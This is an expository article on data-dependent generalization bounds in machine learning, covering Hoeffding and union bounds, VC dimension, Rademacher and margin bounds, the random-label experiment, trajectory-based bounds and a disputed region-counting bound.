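# Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds

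## What does a generalization bound promise, and why do worst-case bounds fail for large models?

A generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the error a trained model will make on new data. Training error cannot serve as that limit, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorizing them. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved the first general bounds around 1970, and Leslie Valiant reformulated the subject for computer science in 1984. Their results hold for every possible source of data, and they add a margin to the training error that accounts for the size of the training set but not its contents. For a modern neural network, that margin is far above 100%, so the bound is correct but uninformative, since error cannot exceed 100% anyway. Data-dependent bounds replace this worst-case analysis with measurements of the training examples and the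 model trained on them.

### The terms of the promise

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (airplanes, cats, ships and so on), will do as a running example. A *sample* $S$ consists of $n$ examples, each an input with its label: a photograph and the word "ship". The theory assumes that the examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every one comes from the same unknown distribution $\mathcal D$ and that none influences another. A *loss* $\ell(h,z)$ scores the prediction of a model $h$ on an example $z$. For classification it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and all losses in this section lie between 0 and 1. Two averages of the loss matter:

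$$R(h)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D}\,[\ell(h,z)],\qquad \hat R_S(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h,z_i).$$

The first is the *population risk*, the error rate on fresh examples. The second is the *empirical risk*, the error rate on the sample. The *generalization gap* is $R(h)-\hat R_S(h)$. We can compute the empirical risk but not the population risk, because $\mathcal D$ is unknown, so most of the work goes into bounding the gap.

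Under a typical bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $S$, the population risk is at most the empirical risk plus some margin. A *certificate* is the number that the bound gives for one model and one sample. At $\delta=0.05$, someone who repeated the whole procedure on 100 fresh samples should expect no more than about five false certificates. A bound is *vacuous* if its certificate is no lower than the error of random guessing, which is 0.9 for ten equally common classes.

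The guarantee holds only under the i.i.d. assumption. Langford pointed out in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) that the independence of the examples is the only assumption in this setup that one cannot verify. A photo collection full of near-duplicates violates independence. The i.i.d. assumption also limits the guarantee to one source of data, so a model trained on one hospital's records has no guarantee for another hospital's patients.

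Some bounds are weaker and limit only the *average* gap over all the samples one might have drawn. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, call these guarantees in expectation the less specific kind. Suppose a theorem puts the average population risk at 0.05. For the one sample in hand, Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds $a$ times its mean with probability at most $1/a$) gives a limit of $0.05/0.05=1$ at 95% confidence, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. Converting in the other direction loses little, because a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$ implies an average gap of at most $\varepsilon+\delta$. For algorithms that make random choices of their own, *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (2020) also separates bounds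 on the risk averaged over those choices, which is the usual PAC-Bayes form, from "single-draw" bounds on the one model produced.

### A model fixed in advance

Suppose somebody fixes the model $h$ before drawing the sample. Its losses on the $n$ examples are then independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $R(h)$, and the question is only how far their average can stray from that mean. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, answers it. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives the derivation in three steps. For any $t>0$, Hoeffding's lemma states that

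$$\mathbb E_S\!\left[e^{tn(R(h)-\hat R_S(h))}\right]\le e^{nt^2/8}.$$

Markov's inequality turns this into a statement about probability: the chance that the gap exceeds $s$ is at most $e^{nt^2/8-nts}$. The exponent is smallest at $t=4s$, where the limit becomes $e^{-2ns^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h)\le \hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

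If a model is chosen without using the sample, the margin does not depend on the model, so a network with a trillion weights gets the same margin as a coin flip.

Test sets work for this reason. If the $n$ examples stay out of training, the model does not depend on them, and the formula gives the simplest *held-out bound*. With 10,000 test examples and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is $\sqrt{2.996/20{,}000}\approx 0.012$, or 1.2 percentage points. A tighter bound is possible for a 0–1 loss because the number of test errors follows a binomial distribution exactly. Langford recommends inverting that distribution by computer. The certificate is then the largest true error rate at which so few test errors would still have probability at least $\delta$. In his example of 38 errors on 100 test examples, with a 10% chance of failure split evenly between the two sides, the square-root formula gives a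 range of 0.26 to 0.50 for the true error rate, and the exact calculation gives 0.30 to 0.47. The advantage grows as errors become rarer. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the exact margin is about 0.4 percentage points at an observed error of 5%. With no errors, the certificate is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, or 0.03 percentage points.

That is the baseline for every other bound in the subject. It requires keeping 10,000 labelled examples out of training, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how scarce the data are.

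### A model chosen from the data

The argument fails when the choice of model depends on the sample. A lookup table that stores every training photograph with its label, and guesses on everything else, has an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of about 0.9. Its training losses are all zero by construction rather than independent draws with mean $R(h)$, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them.

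Selecting a classifier for its low training error can invalidate a bound meant for a fixed model, even without any memorizing. Suppose a two-class problem has ten training examples, and each of 1,024 classifiers labels every possible input by its own coin flips. Each classifier has a population risk of one half and a $2^{-10}=1/1024$ chance of getting all ten examples right, so the probability that at least one does is about 63%. For that classifier, the fixed-model formula at 95% confidence would give a certificate of 0.39, which is false because its population risk is still one half.

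The repair is to ask for a statement about all the candidates together. Let $\mathcal H$ be a finite class of $|\mathcal H|$ models, settled before the sample arrives. For each model the chance of a gap above $s$ is at most $e^{-2ns^2}$, and the chance that *some* model has such a gap is at most the sum of the separate chances, $|\mathcal H|\,e^{-2ns^2}$. This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in $\mathcal H$ at once,

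$$R(h)-\hat R_S(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The statement covers every model in the class, so it holds for whichever one the algorithm picks, regardless of how it picks. *Uniform convergence* means that empirical and population risk are close for all models in a class at once. For the coin-flip classifiers, the margin becomes 0.70, which is vacuous, as it should be.

The number of models enters only through its logarithm, so the price of choice looks modest. Picking the best of 1,000 models on a 10,000-example test set raises the margin from 1.2 points to 2.2. But neural networks come from very large classes. Suppose a network has one million parameters and the computer stores each in 32 bits. (Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues do the same count with 64 bits.) There are at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ different settings, so $\ln|\mathcal H|$ is about 22.2 million.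 With $n=60{,}000$ examples,

$$\sqrt{\frac{22{,}180{,}710+3}{120{,}000}}\approx 13.6.$$

A margin of 13.6 is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 1, which is still uninformative, would take 11 million examples. With 60,000 examples, a margin of 0.1 is possible only if about 1,700 bits are enough to index every member of the class, which limits the model to 54 parameters.

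### Counting behaviours instead of parameters

The count $|\mathcal H|$ may be too crude. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and weights are in theory real numbers, so $\ln|\mathcal H|$ is infinite even for the class of straight lines. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways the class can label $n$ inputs, choosing the inputs that make this number largest. With two possible labels, the number is at most $2^n$. A class *shatters* a set of $n$ inputs if it can produce all $2^n$ labelings of them, and its *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set it shatters.

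Threshold rules on a line answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. There are infinitely many of them, but none can label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1, so the class shatters no pair of points and its VC dimension is 1. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. Once $n$ exceeds the VC dimension $d$, the number of labelings is at most $(en/d)^d$, which is polynomial in $n$, and the union bound becomes usable again. The proof handles the infinitely many possible inputs outside the sample by comparing the sample with an imaginary second "ghost" sample of the same size, so that only $2n$ inputs matter.

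How many examples does this take? The original proof needed on the order of $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ for a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. Dudley, Haussler and Talagrand supplied the tools that removed the factor $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, state the sharp worst-case answer:

$$n=\Theta\!\left(\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

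(Their own theorem extends the same rate to real-valued functions.) The symbol $\Theta$ means that the formula is both an upper and a lower bound, up to constant factors. When some model in the class makes no errors, the required sample size falls to order $d/\varepsilon$, though *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) notes that a learner that only minimizes training error may then need an extra factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

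Because the worst-case bound is sharp, a better proof would not make it useful for large models. The VC dimension of a neural network can also exceed its number of weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) covers networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It shows that with $W$ weights in $L$ layers, the largest possible VC dimension is of order $WL\log W$ for any realistic depth. The lower bound comes from a construction that stores the labels of many inputs in the binary digits of a single weight and uses the later layers to read them out. Even if the VC dimension $d$ were only one million for a network with a million weights, guaranteeing a gap of at most $\varepsilon=0.1$ would require something like $d/\varepsilon^2=100$ million examples.

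VC bounds have the wrong trend as well as the wrong size. They get worse as a network grows, while measured error on new data usually falls or stays level. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) count this mismatch against the whole approach.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether ordinary training on ordinary photographs could come near these networks' theoretical capacity. They took standard image networks, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, and trained again with the same settings. The table gives accuracies in percent for training without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

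| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, with over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Networks could also fit random pixels in place of the photographs. The usual regularizers did not prevent fitting in most cases, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues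 corrupted a fraction of the labels, the training error stayed at zero and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew.

A worst-case bound, whose margin depends only on the class of models and on $n$, has to hold for every distribution. This includes the one where labels are random, and there the small Inception network has a gap of about 0.90, so the margin must be at least about 0.90. The margin is the same when the labels are true and the actual gap is 0.14. Capacity has the same value in both columns of the table, so it cannot explain the difference between them. It does not explain the differences within the true-label column either, where the fully connected network with three hidden layers has the most parameters of the four and generalizes far worse than Inception.

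Later experiments turned the test into a measurement. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that transformers, the networks behind language models, store between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter when trained on random sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts the figure at about 0.78 for a different family of transformers trained on random labels, and again storage grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count. By that standard the CIFAR-10 result should surprise nobody. The 50,000 random labels of the training set carry about 166,000 bits, which for the small Inception network is a tenth of a bit per parameter. (The architectures differ, so the comparison is loose, but there is plenty of room in it.)

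The experiment's implications for theory in general are more contentious. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) limits the lesson to bounds that depend only on the architecture and to closely related bounds. The experiment does not show that networks fail to generalize. Wilson (2025) goes further, arguing in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that generalization never needed rethinking. A Gaussian process, a much older method that works with a probability distribution over functions, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results. It fits noisy labels perfectly and still generalizes reasonably well. Wilson adds that bounds can stay informative for a model class that can fit noise if they weight individual models in advance, as some decades-old bounds do.

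In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) are unconvinced by explanations of this kind. They argue that the classical theorems connect the simplicity of a *class* to a small gap, whereas the newer accounts call an individual model simple because of some property, such as small parameters or a short description, without a theorem connecting that property to a small gap. Wilson has the better case only on certificates, since a bound that fixes each model's weight in advance is a theorem and holds for whatever model training returns. The objection still applies to the question of why training should return a model with a large weight.

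### Where the data can enter

To distinguish between the two columns of the table, a bound must depend on something besides the class and $n$. It can depend on the inputs, the labels, the learned model, or how the algorithm's output responds to the sample. Each of these makes the guarantee more specific but involves a tradeoff.

The mildest change is to count how many labelings the class can produce on the $n$ inputs actually in the sample, rather than on the worst possible $n$ inputs. The only drawback is that the margin is no longer known before the data are collected. This change helps when the real inputs are easier than the worst ones, for instance when they lie close to a low-dimensional surface. But the networks in the table fitted random labels on real photographs, so for them the count on the actual inputs is about as large as in the worst case.

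A bound must use the labels to distinguish real structure from noise. One can consider only models that make no training errors, or measure the margin by which a model gets its answers right. But no theorem guarantees in advance that such a bound will be tight, and it will be loose if the labels turn out to be noisy.

A bound can also depend on the learned model. The union bound above gave every model an equal share of the failure probability $\delta$, but the shares can differ if they are chosen before seeing the sample. Models with larger shares then get a smaller margin, and the rest get a larger one. Vapnik's structural risk minimization is an early version of this approach. It sorts models in advance into classes of growing capacity and sets the margin by the first class that contains the learned model. If training selects a model with a small share, the bound is still valid but loose.

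The last possibility is to study the algorithm itself, by asking how much its output changes when the sample changes. This gives up generality, since a new training method needs a new analysis, and often computability too, because the answer depends on samples that nobody drew. The details decide whether it helps. *Uniform stability* takes the largest change in loss that replacing one example can cause, over all possible samples, mislabelled ones included, so Zhang and colleagues could rule it out as an explanation with the same experiment. A more recent approach follows the set of parameter values that training actually visits. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, write the resulting margins in a common form, roughly

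$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of the visited set}+\text{dependence of that set on the data}+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The second term accounts for the set's dependence on the data. Leroux and colleagues note that this term is intractable for practical optimizers, and some of the work they survey replaces it with stability assumptions.

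## Which properties of a training set limit how far a model class can overfit it?

Counting labelings treats a class as prone to overfitting if it *can* produce many of them on the sample. *Rademacher complexity*, which Bartlett and Mendelson put into its standard form in 2002, instead measures how well, on average, the best-fitting model in the class matches labels assigned to the sample's inputs by coin flips. If the match is good, a good fit to the real labels is little evidence that the model will generalize.

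### Fitting coin flips

Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For a class $\mathcal F$ of real-valued functions, the *empirical Rademacher complexity* on the sample is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

For each draw of signs, the supremum measures how well the best-matching function agrees with them, and the expectation averages this agreement over draws. The complexity is 0 for a single function and 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of $\pm1$ on the sample.

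The threshold rules from the last section, with outputs $+1$ below the cut-off and $-1$ above it, show how the complexity depends on the inputs. On two distinct inputs, the rules match three of the four sign patterns perfectly and reach a correlation of at most 0 with the fourth, so the complexity is 3/4. If the two inputs coincide, the rules can match only the two patterns with equal signs, and the complexity falls to 1/2, although the VC dimension of the class is still 1.

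To get a bound, apply the definition to the losses. Write $\ell\circ\mathcal H$ for the class of functions $z\mapsto\ell(h,z)$. In the form that Leroux and colleagues give, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in $\mathcal H$ at once,

$$R(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\ell\circ\mathcal H)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof has two steps. Symmetrization brings in the signs, using a ghost sample $S'$ of the same size. The population risk is the average of the empirical risk on $S'$, so the largest gap in the class is, on average, no more than the average of

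$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell(h,z_i')-\ell(h,z_i)\big].$$

Swapping $z_i$ and $z_i'$ flips the sign of the $i$-th term but leaves this average unchanged, since both come from the same distribution. We can therefore multiply each term by $\sigma_i$. Splitting the sum into its primed and unprimed halves gives two copies of the average Rademacher complexity, hence the factor 2.

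McDiarmid's inequality then turns the statement about averages into one that holds with high probability for the sample in hand. If changing any one of $n$ independent examples moves a quantity by at most $c$, that quantity exceeds its mean by $s$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2s^2/(nc^2)}$. Here the quantity is the largest gap minus $2\hat{\mathfrak R}_S$, whose mean is at most 0. Changing one example moves the gap by at most $1/n$ and the other term by at most $2/n$, so $c=3/n$. Setting the probability bound to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives the last term of the bound. At $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this term is 3.7 percentage points, three times the simple held-out margin, not counting the complexity term.

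With two classes the 0–1 loss is $(1-y\,h(x))/2$, and a random sign times a label is still a random sign, so the complexity of the losses is half that of the classifiers whatever the labels are. The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues in effect measures the classifiers' complexity from one draw, and for large networks the result is close to the maximum. Such an experiment can show that a class is too complex for a useful bound, but it cannot show that the complexity is low, because training may miss the best possible fit. Useful bounds come from classes where one can prove an upper limit on that fit.

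### Length instead of dimension

Linear functions are the cleanest case. Take all $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|\le B$. For given signs the best $w$ has length $B$ and points along $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, so

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\Big\|^2}=\frac{B\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}}{n}.$$

The inequality holds because a mean never exceeds the root of the mean square. In the last step the cross terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\,x_i\cdot x_j$ average to zero. (The true value is never below about 71% of this limit, so little is lost.)

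With $B=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and inputs of length 1, the value is $10\times100/10{,}000=0.10$. If half the inputs have length 0.1, the sum of squares drops from 10,000 to 5,050 and the value to about 0.071. A formula that used only the longest possible input would still give 0.10. The value doesn't depend directly on the number of coordinates. A linear classifier on a million coordinates has a VC dimension of about a million, which is too large to give a useful bound with 10,000 examples, but its Rademacher complexity is small if its weight vector and inputs are short.

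These functions produce scores, though, and classification uses only the sign of the score. Multiplying $w$ by 100 changes no prediction and multiplies the complexity by 100. The *margin* of an example, $y f(x)$ for a label $y=\pm1$, gives the scores a meaning: it is positive for a right answer and large for a confident one. Fix a threshold $\gamma>0$ and use a loss that is 1 for negative margins, 0 for margins above $\gamma$, and a straight ramp in between. The ramp has slope $1/\gamma$, and a function with that slope multiplies Rademacher complexity by at most $1/\gamma$. The result is the margin bound,

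$$R(f)\le\hat R^\gamma_S(f)+\frac{2}{\gamma}\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R^\gamma_S(f)$ is the fraction of the sample with margin below $\gamma$. For the unit-length inputs above and $\gamma=1$, the last two terms come to 0.237. A classifier that leaves 5% of the sample below that margin gets a certificate of about 0.29.

The labels affect the bound through the margins. If the labels are coin flips, every classifier has a population risk of one half, so the bound implies that at least 26% of the sample must fall short of margin 1. Short inputs reduce the complexity term, but they also make a given margin harder to reach, which offsets some of the benefit. When $B=10$, an input of length 0.1 has a score of at most 1, so half the sample in the second example could at best just reach margin 1. Halving $\gamma$ to accommodate these inputs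 would double the complexity term to 0.28.

Strictly, one must fix $\gamma$ and $B$ before seeing the data. A union bound over a grid of values lets one choose them from the grid afterwards, and allowing 20 combinations raises the last term only from 3.7 points to 5.2.

### Norm bounds for networks

Can the same trick work for deep networks? Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extended it to them. The spectral norm $\|W_j\|_2$ of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The norm $\|W_j\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the weight vectors of the layer's units. For $L$ layers and inputs of length at most $X$, the bound as it appears in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) simplifies to

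$$R(f)\le\hat R_S^\gamma(f)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{X}{\gamma\sqrt n}\prod_{j=1}^L\|W_j\|_2\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\left(\frac{\|W_j\|_{2,1}}{\|W_j\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The product solves the scaling problem. In a network of ReLU layers without offsets, doubling every matrix multiplies all margins by $2^L$ without changing any prediction, so repeated doubling could make a bound that used the raw margin arbitrarily small. The product also grows by $2^L$, which cancels the increase in the margins.

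That product also makes the bound too large to be useful. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five layers has spectral norm 2 and a ratio of the two norms of 20, with $X=\gamma$ and $n=60{,}000$. These values are modest for a reasonably wide network. The product is 32 and the factor after it is about 224, so dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives a limit of 29 on an error rate, which can never exceed 1. With ten such layers, the product would be 32 times larger. The product allows for an input that every layer stretches as much as it can, and real photographs may not be stretched that far.

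*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) computed a later norm-based bound, from Galanti and colleagues (2023), that takes advantage of sparse connections. The bound was $3.14\times10^8$ percent for a convolutional network on MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and $3.80\times10^{21}$ percent for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The networks' test errors were 0.50% and 5.84%. Bazinet and colleagues attribute the size of the bounds to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, which keeps decreasing as the network's scores grow and so drives the weights up.

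Spectral-norm bounds can rise as the training set grows, even while test error falls. According to the Alignment Forum post *Re: uniform convergence bounds, you say*, Nagarajan and Kolter found this in 2019 when they trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes, until 99% of the training data had a margin of at least 10. Valle-Pérez and Louis also note that the bounds rose. The norms must therefore have grown faster than the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator. This is a worse problem than looseness, because multiplying the bound by a constant would not correct the trend.

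### Leaving out the bad models

The supremum in Rademacher complexity ranges over the whole class, including poor models that training would never return. *Local* Rademacher complexity, which Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson developed in a 2005 paper, restricts the supremum to models with low risk. This helps because a loss between 0 and 1 with mean $r$ has variance at most $r$, so the average loss of a model with risk $r$ on $n$ examples fluctuates by at most about $\sqrt{r/n}$ rather than $\sqrt{1/n}$.

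Let $\psi(r)$ be an upper limit on the complexity of the part of the class with risk at most $r$. As $r$ shrinks, $\psi(r)$ shrinks too, but more slowly, and the two meet at a point $r^*$ where $\psi(r^*)=r^*$. For any fixed $K>1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$R(h)\le\frac{K}{K-1}\hat R_S(h)+cK\left(r^*+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for a numerical constant $c$. For a class of VC dimension $d$, $\psi(r)$ is about $\sqrt{dr/n}$ up to logarithms, which puts $r^*$ at about $d/n$. With $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$ that is 0.01, against $\sqrt{d/n}=0.1$ for the whole class. The faster rate needs a model with few training errors. If the empirical risk is 0.2, the factor $K/(K-1)$ adds a fraction of 0.2, and the best choice of $K$ leaves an excess of order $\sqrt{0.2\,r^*}$.

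For linear functions the data decide how much localizing helps. Let $\lambda_j$ be the mean square of the inputs along their $j$-th principal direction. The functions with $\|w\|\le B$ and mean squared output at most $r$ have complexity at most

$$\sqrt{\frac2n\sum_j\min(r,B^2\lambda_j)}.$$

Suppose the 10,000 unit-length inputs of the earlier example are spread evenly over just 20 directions. The two sides then meet at $r^*=40/10{,}000=0.004$, where the whole class had 0.10. Inputs spread over thousands of directions would gain much less. (The 0.004 is before constants, and the constants in these theorems are large.)

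Large networks do not benefit in the same way. If a class can change its answer at any training point without changing its answers elsewhere, it contains models with almost zero risk that still match any assignment of signs to the sample. For such a class, $\psi(r)$ stays near its maximum of 1/2 however small $r$ gets.

### How well the labels line up with the inputs

Labels can enter a bound more directly than through margins. Arora, Du and colleagues did this in *Fine-grained analysis of optimization and generalization for overparameterized two-layer neural networks* (2019). They studied very wide two-layer ReLU networks that gradient descent trains from a small random start, with unit-length inputs and labels $\pm1$. The inputs define an $n\times n$ matrix of similarities,

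$$H_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)\big)}{2\pi},$$

and with $y$ as the vector of labels, the main term of the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}.$$

The bound follows from a Rademacher complexity argument. Fitting the labels moves the weights a distance of about $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ from their starting point, and the networks within that distance form a class whose complexity is proportional to the distance. The class is therefore smaller when the weights can fit the labels by moving less.

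Labels $y$ are "easy" when they lie mostly along eigenvectors of $H$ with large eigenvalues, because a component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ adds its square divided by $\lambda$ to $y^\top H^{-1}y$. Labels that follow the main patterns of similarity among the inputs are easy in this sense. If all the labels lay along one eigenvector with eigenvalue $n/10$, the measure would be $\sqrt{20/n}$, or 0.045 for 10,000 examples. Random labels have, on average, equal squared components along all eigenvectors, so the average of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is the sum of the $1/\lambda_j$. Every diagonal entry of $H$ is 1/2, so the eigenvalues sum to $n/2$ and their reciprocals sum to at least $2n$. The measure for random labels is therefore about 2 or more, which is vacuous, whatever the inputs are.

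A bound needs this separation to explain the random-label experiment, and Arora and colleagues confirmed it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The theorem requires a network so wide that its internal features barely change during training, which makes it behave like a method with the fixed similarity matrix $H$. In networks used in practice, the features change a good deal, so the measure is a plausible indicator of generalization but doesn't guarantee it.

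### The weights that training visits

Arora and colleagues could work out how far training moves the weights. For ordinary networks one can instead record where it goes and treat the visited weights as the class. The simplest measure of such a set is its *covering number* $N$, the fewest small balls needed to cover it. If the loss hardly changes within a ball, a union bound over the centres is enough. In the version for training trajectories that Leroux and colleagues credit to Andreeva and colleagues (2024), the margin for a loss between 0 and 1 is a small rounding term plus

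$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}+3\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The quantity $I_\infty$ measures how strongly the visited set depends on the sample. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any joint event is more probable than it would be if the two were independent.

Much of the recent work refines the first term. The *Minkowski dimension* of a set is the rate at which $\ln N$ grows with $\ln(1/\text{radius})$ as the balls shrink. It is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a surface. Şimşekli and colleagues (2020) replace the number of parameters with this dimension in their bound. With 60,000 examples and a loss that changes no faster than the weights do, a dimension of one million gives a margin of about 19, and a dimension of 5 gives 0.04. However, a finite list of weights has dimension 0, so the dimension describes an idealized, endless trajectory.

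Andreeva and colleagues therefore use measures that make sense for finitely many points. One, known in topology as a *lifetime sum*, takes the shortest tree of straight segments connecting all the recorded weights and adds up the segment lengths, each raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Weights that cluster contribute short segments. Another, *positive magnitude*, is roughly the number of points one can tell apart at a scale $s$. Two points at distance $t$ have magnitude $2/(1+e^{-st})$, which rises from 1 when they coincide to 2 when they are far apart.

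This work tightens the first term of the bound, but getting useful certificates depends on controlling $I_\infty$ in the second. A run of 100,000 steps visits at most 100,000 points, so $\ln N$ is at most 11.5 without any geometric argument, and with 60,000 examples the first term is already below 0.04. Keeping the second term below 0.10 would require $I_\infty$ to be at most 130 nats, or under 190 bits of dependence on 60,000 images. $I_\infty$ is typically infinite for a deterministic algorithm with inputs from a continuous distribution.

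Tuci and colleagues (2026) replace $I_\infty$ with a stability constant $\beta_n$, which limits how much the losses along the trajectory can change for each example replaced. The resulting guarantee holds only on average over samples and has a slower rate. Whether the bound uses dimension, lifetime sums or positive magnitude, the margin is at least $2\beta_n^{1/3}$. Even with $\beta_n=1/n$ and 60,000 examples, that is at least 0.05, whatever the shape of the trajectory. Applying the bound also requires proving a value of $\beta_n$ for the optimizer in question. The survey by Leroux and colleagues compares these bounds by their form and assumptions, and reports no numerical certificates.

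### What one can actually compute

Bazinet and colleagues complain that many norm-based bounds contain universal constants that nobody can evaluate. Bounds based on other quantities can have the same problem. Even when the quantity is easy to measure, the bound gives no certificate if it also contains a term that the sample does not determine.

| Measure | What it needs | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
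| Rademacher complexity of linear functions with a norm limit | Inputs | Nothing |
| Margin bound for the same class | Inputs, labels, scores | Nothing |
| Spectral-norm bound in its usual form | Weights, margins | Constants and logarithmic factors |
| Local complexity | Inputs | $r^*$, outside linear and similar classes |
| Label alignment in wide networks | Inputs, labels | The constant in a remainder term, and whether the network is wide enough |
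| Lifetime sums and positive magnitude | Recorded weights | $I_\infty$ or $\beta_n$, and how fast the loss changes with the weights |

### A disputed bound from counting regions

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) present a bound that can be computed from the training set alone, has no unknown constants and applies to any network unmodified. Such a bound would be a large advance. They divide the space of examples into $K$ regions and count how many of the $n$ training examples fall in each region, $n_i$. The margin depends on these counts, chiefly through $\sum_i(n_i/n)^2$, which is $1/K$ when every region holds the same number of examples and 1 when a single region holds them all. Using more regions reduces this sum but increases another term, which grows with the number of occupied regions.

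A June 2026 revision tests the bound on 30 networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1,281,167 images, using 200 regions and 95% confidence. The bounds on the error range from 40.1% to 55.9% with regions around random points in pixel space, and from 30.0% to 45.7% with regions that a clustering algorithm finds on the separate validation images. The networks' test errors range from 11.8% to 30.1%. Random guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes has an error of 99.9%, so all of these bounds are non-vacuous by the usual standard.

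Bazinet and colleagues computed bounds of 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90% error, and they class the bound as vacuous. This is compatible with the non-vacuous result on ImageNet, which has more than 20 times as many training images as either dataset. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, which makes the threshold for "non-vacuous" easier to meet. Bazinet and colleagues also required 99% confidence and included a penalty for searching over 24 settings. Than and Phan themselves say the bound is useful above roughly 10,000 examples.

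Bazinet and colleagues also challenged the validity of the original experiments, which built the regions by clustering the training set, although the theorem requires regions chosen independently of it. With random regions, the only valid choice when no data beyond the training set is available, they found the bound vacuous on both collections. The 2026 revision states the requirement and uses the random and validation-based regions above. It also tries regions in the feature space of a pretrained ResNet-18, but these violate the requirement if that network learned from the same ImageNet images, as is usual.

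A more basic problem is that the formula cannot be a valid bound for every trained model. In the revised results with pixel-space regions, the limit minus the training error is 36.65 points for all 30 networks, because this margin depends only on the images and the regions. The lookup table from the last section, which stores every training image and guesses on the rest, has a training error of 0. The formula would therefore give a limit of 36.65% for the table, but its true error is about 99.9%.

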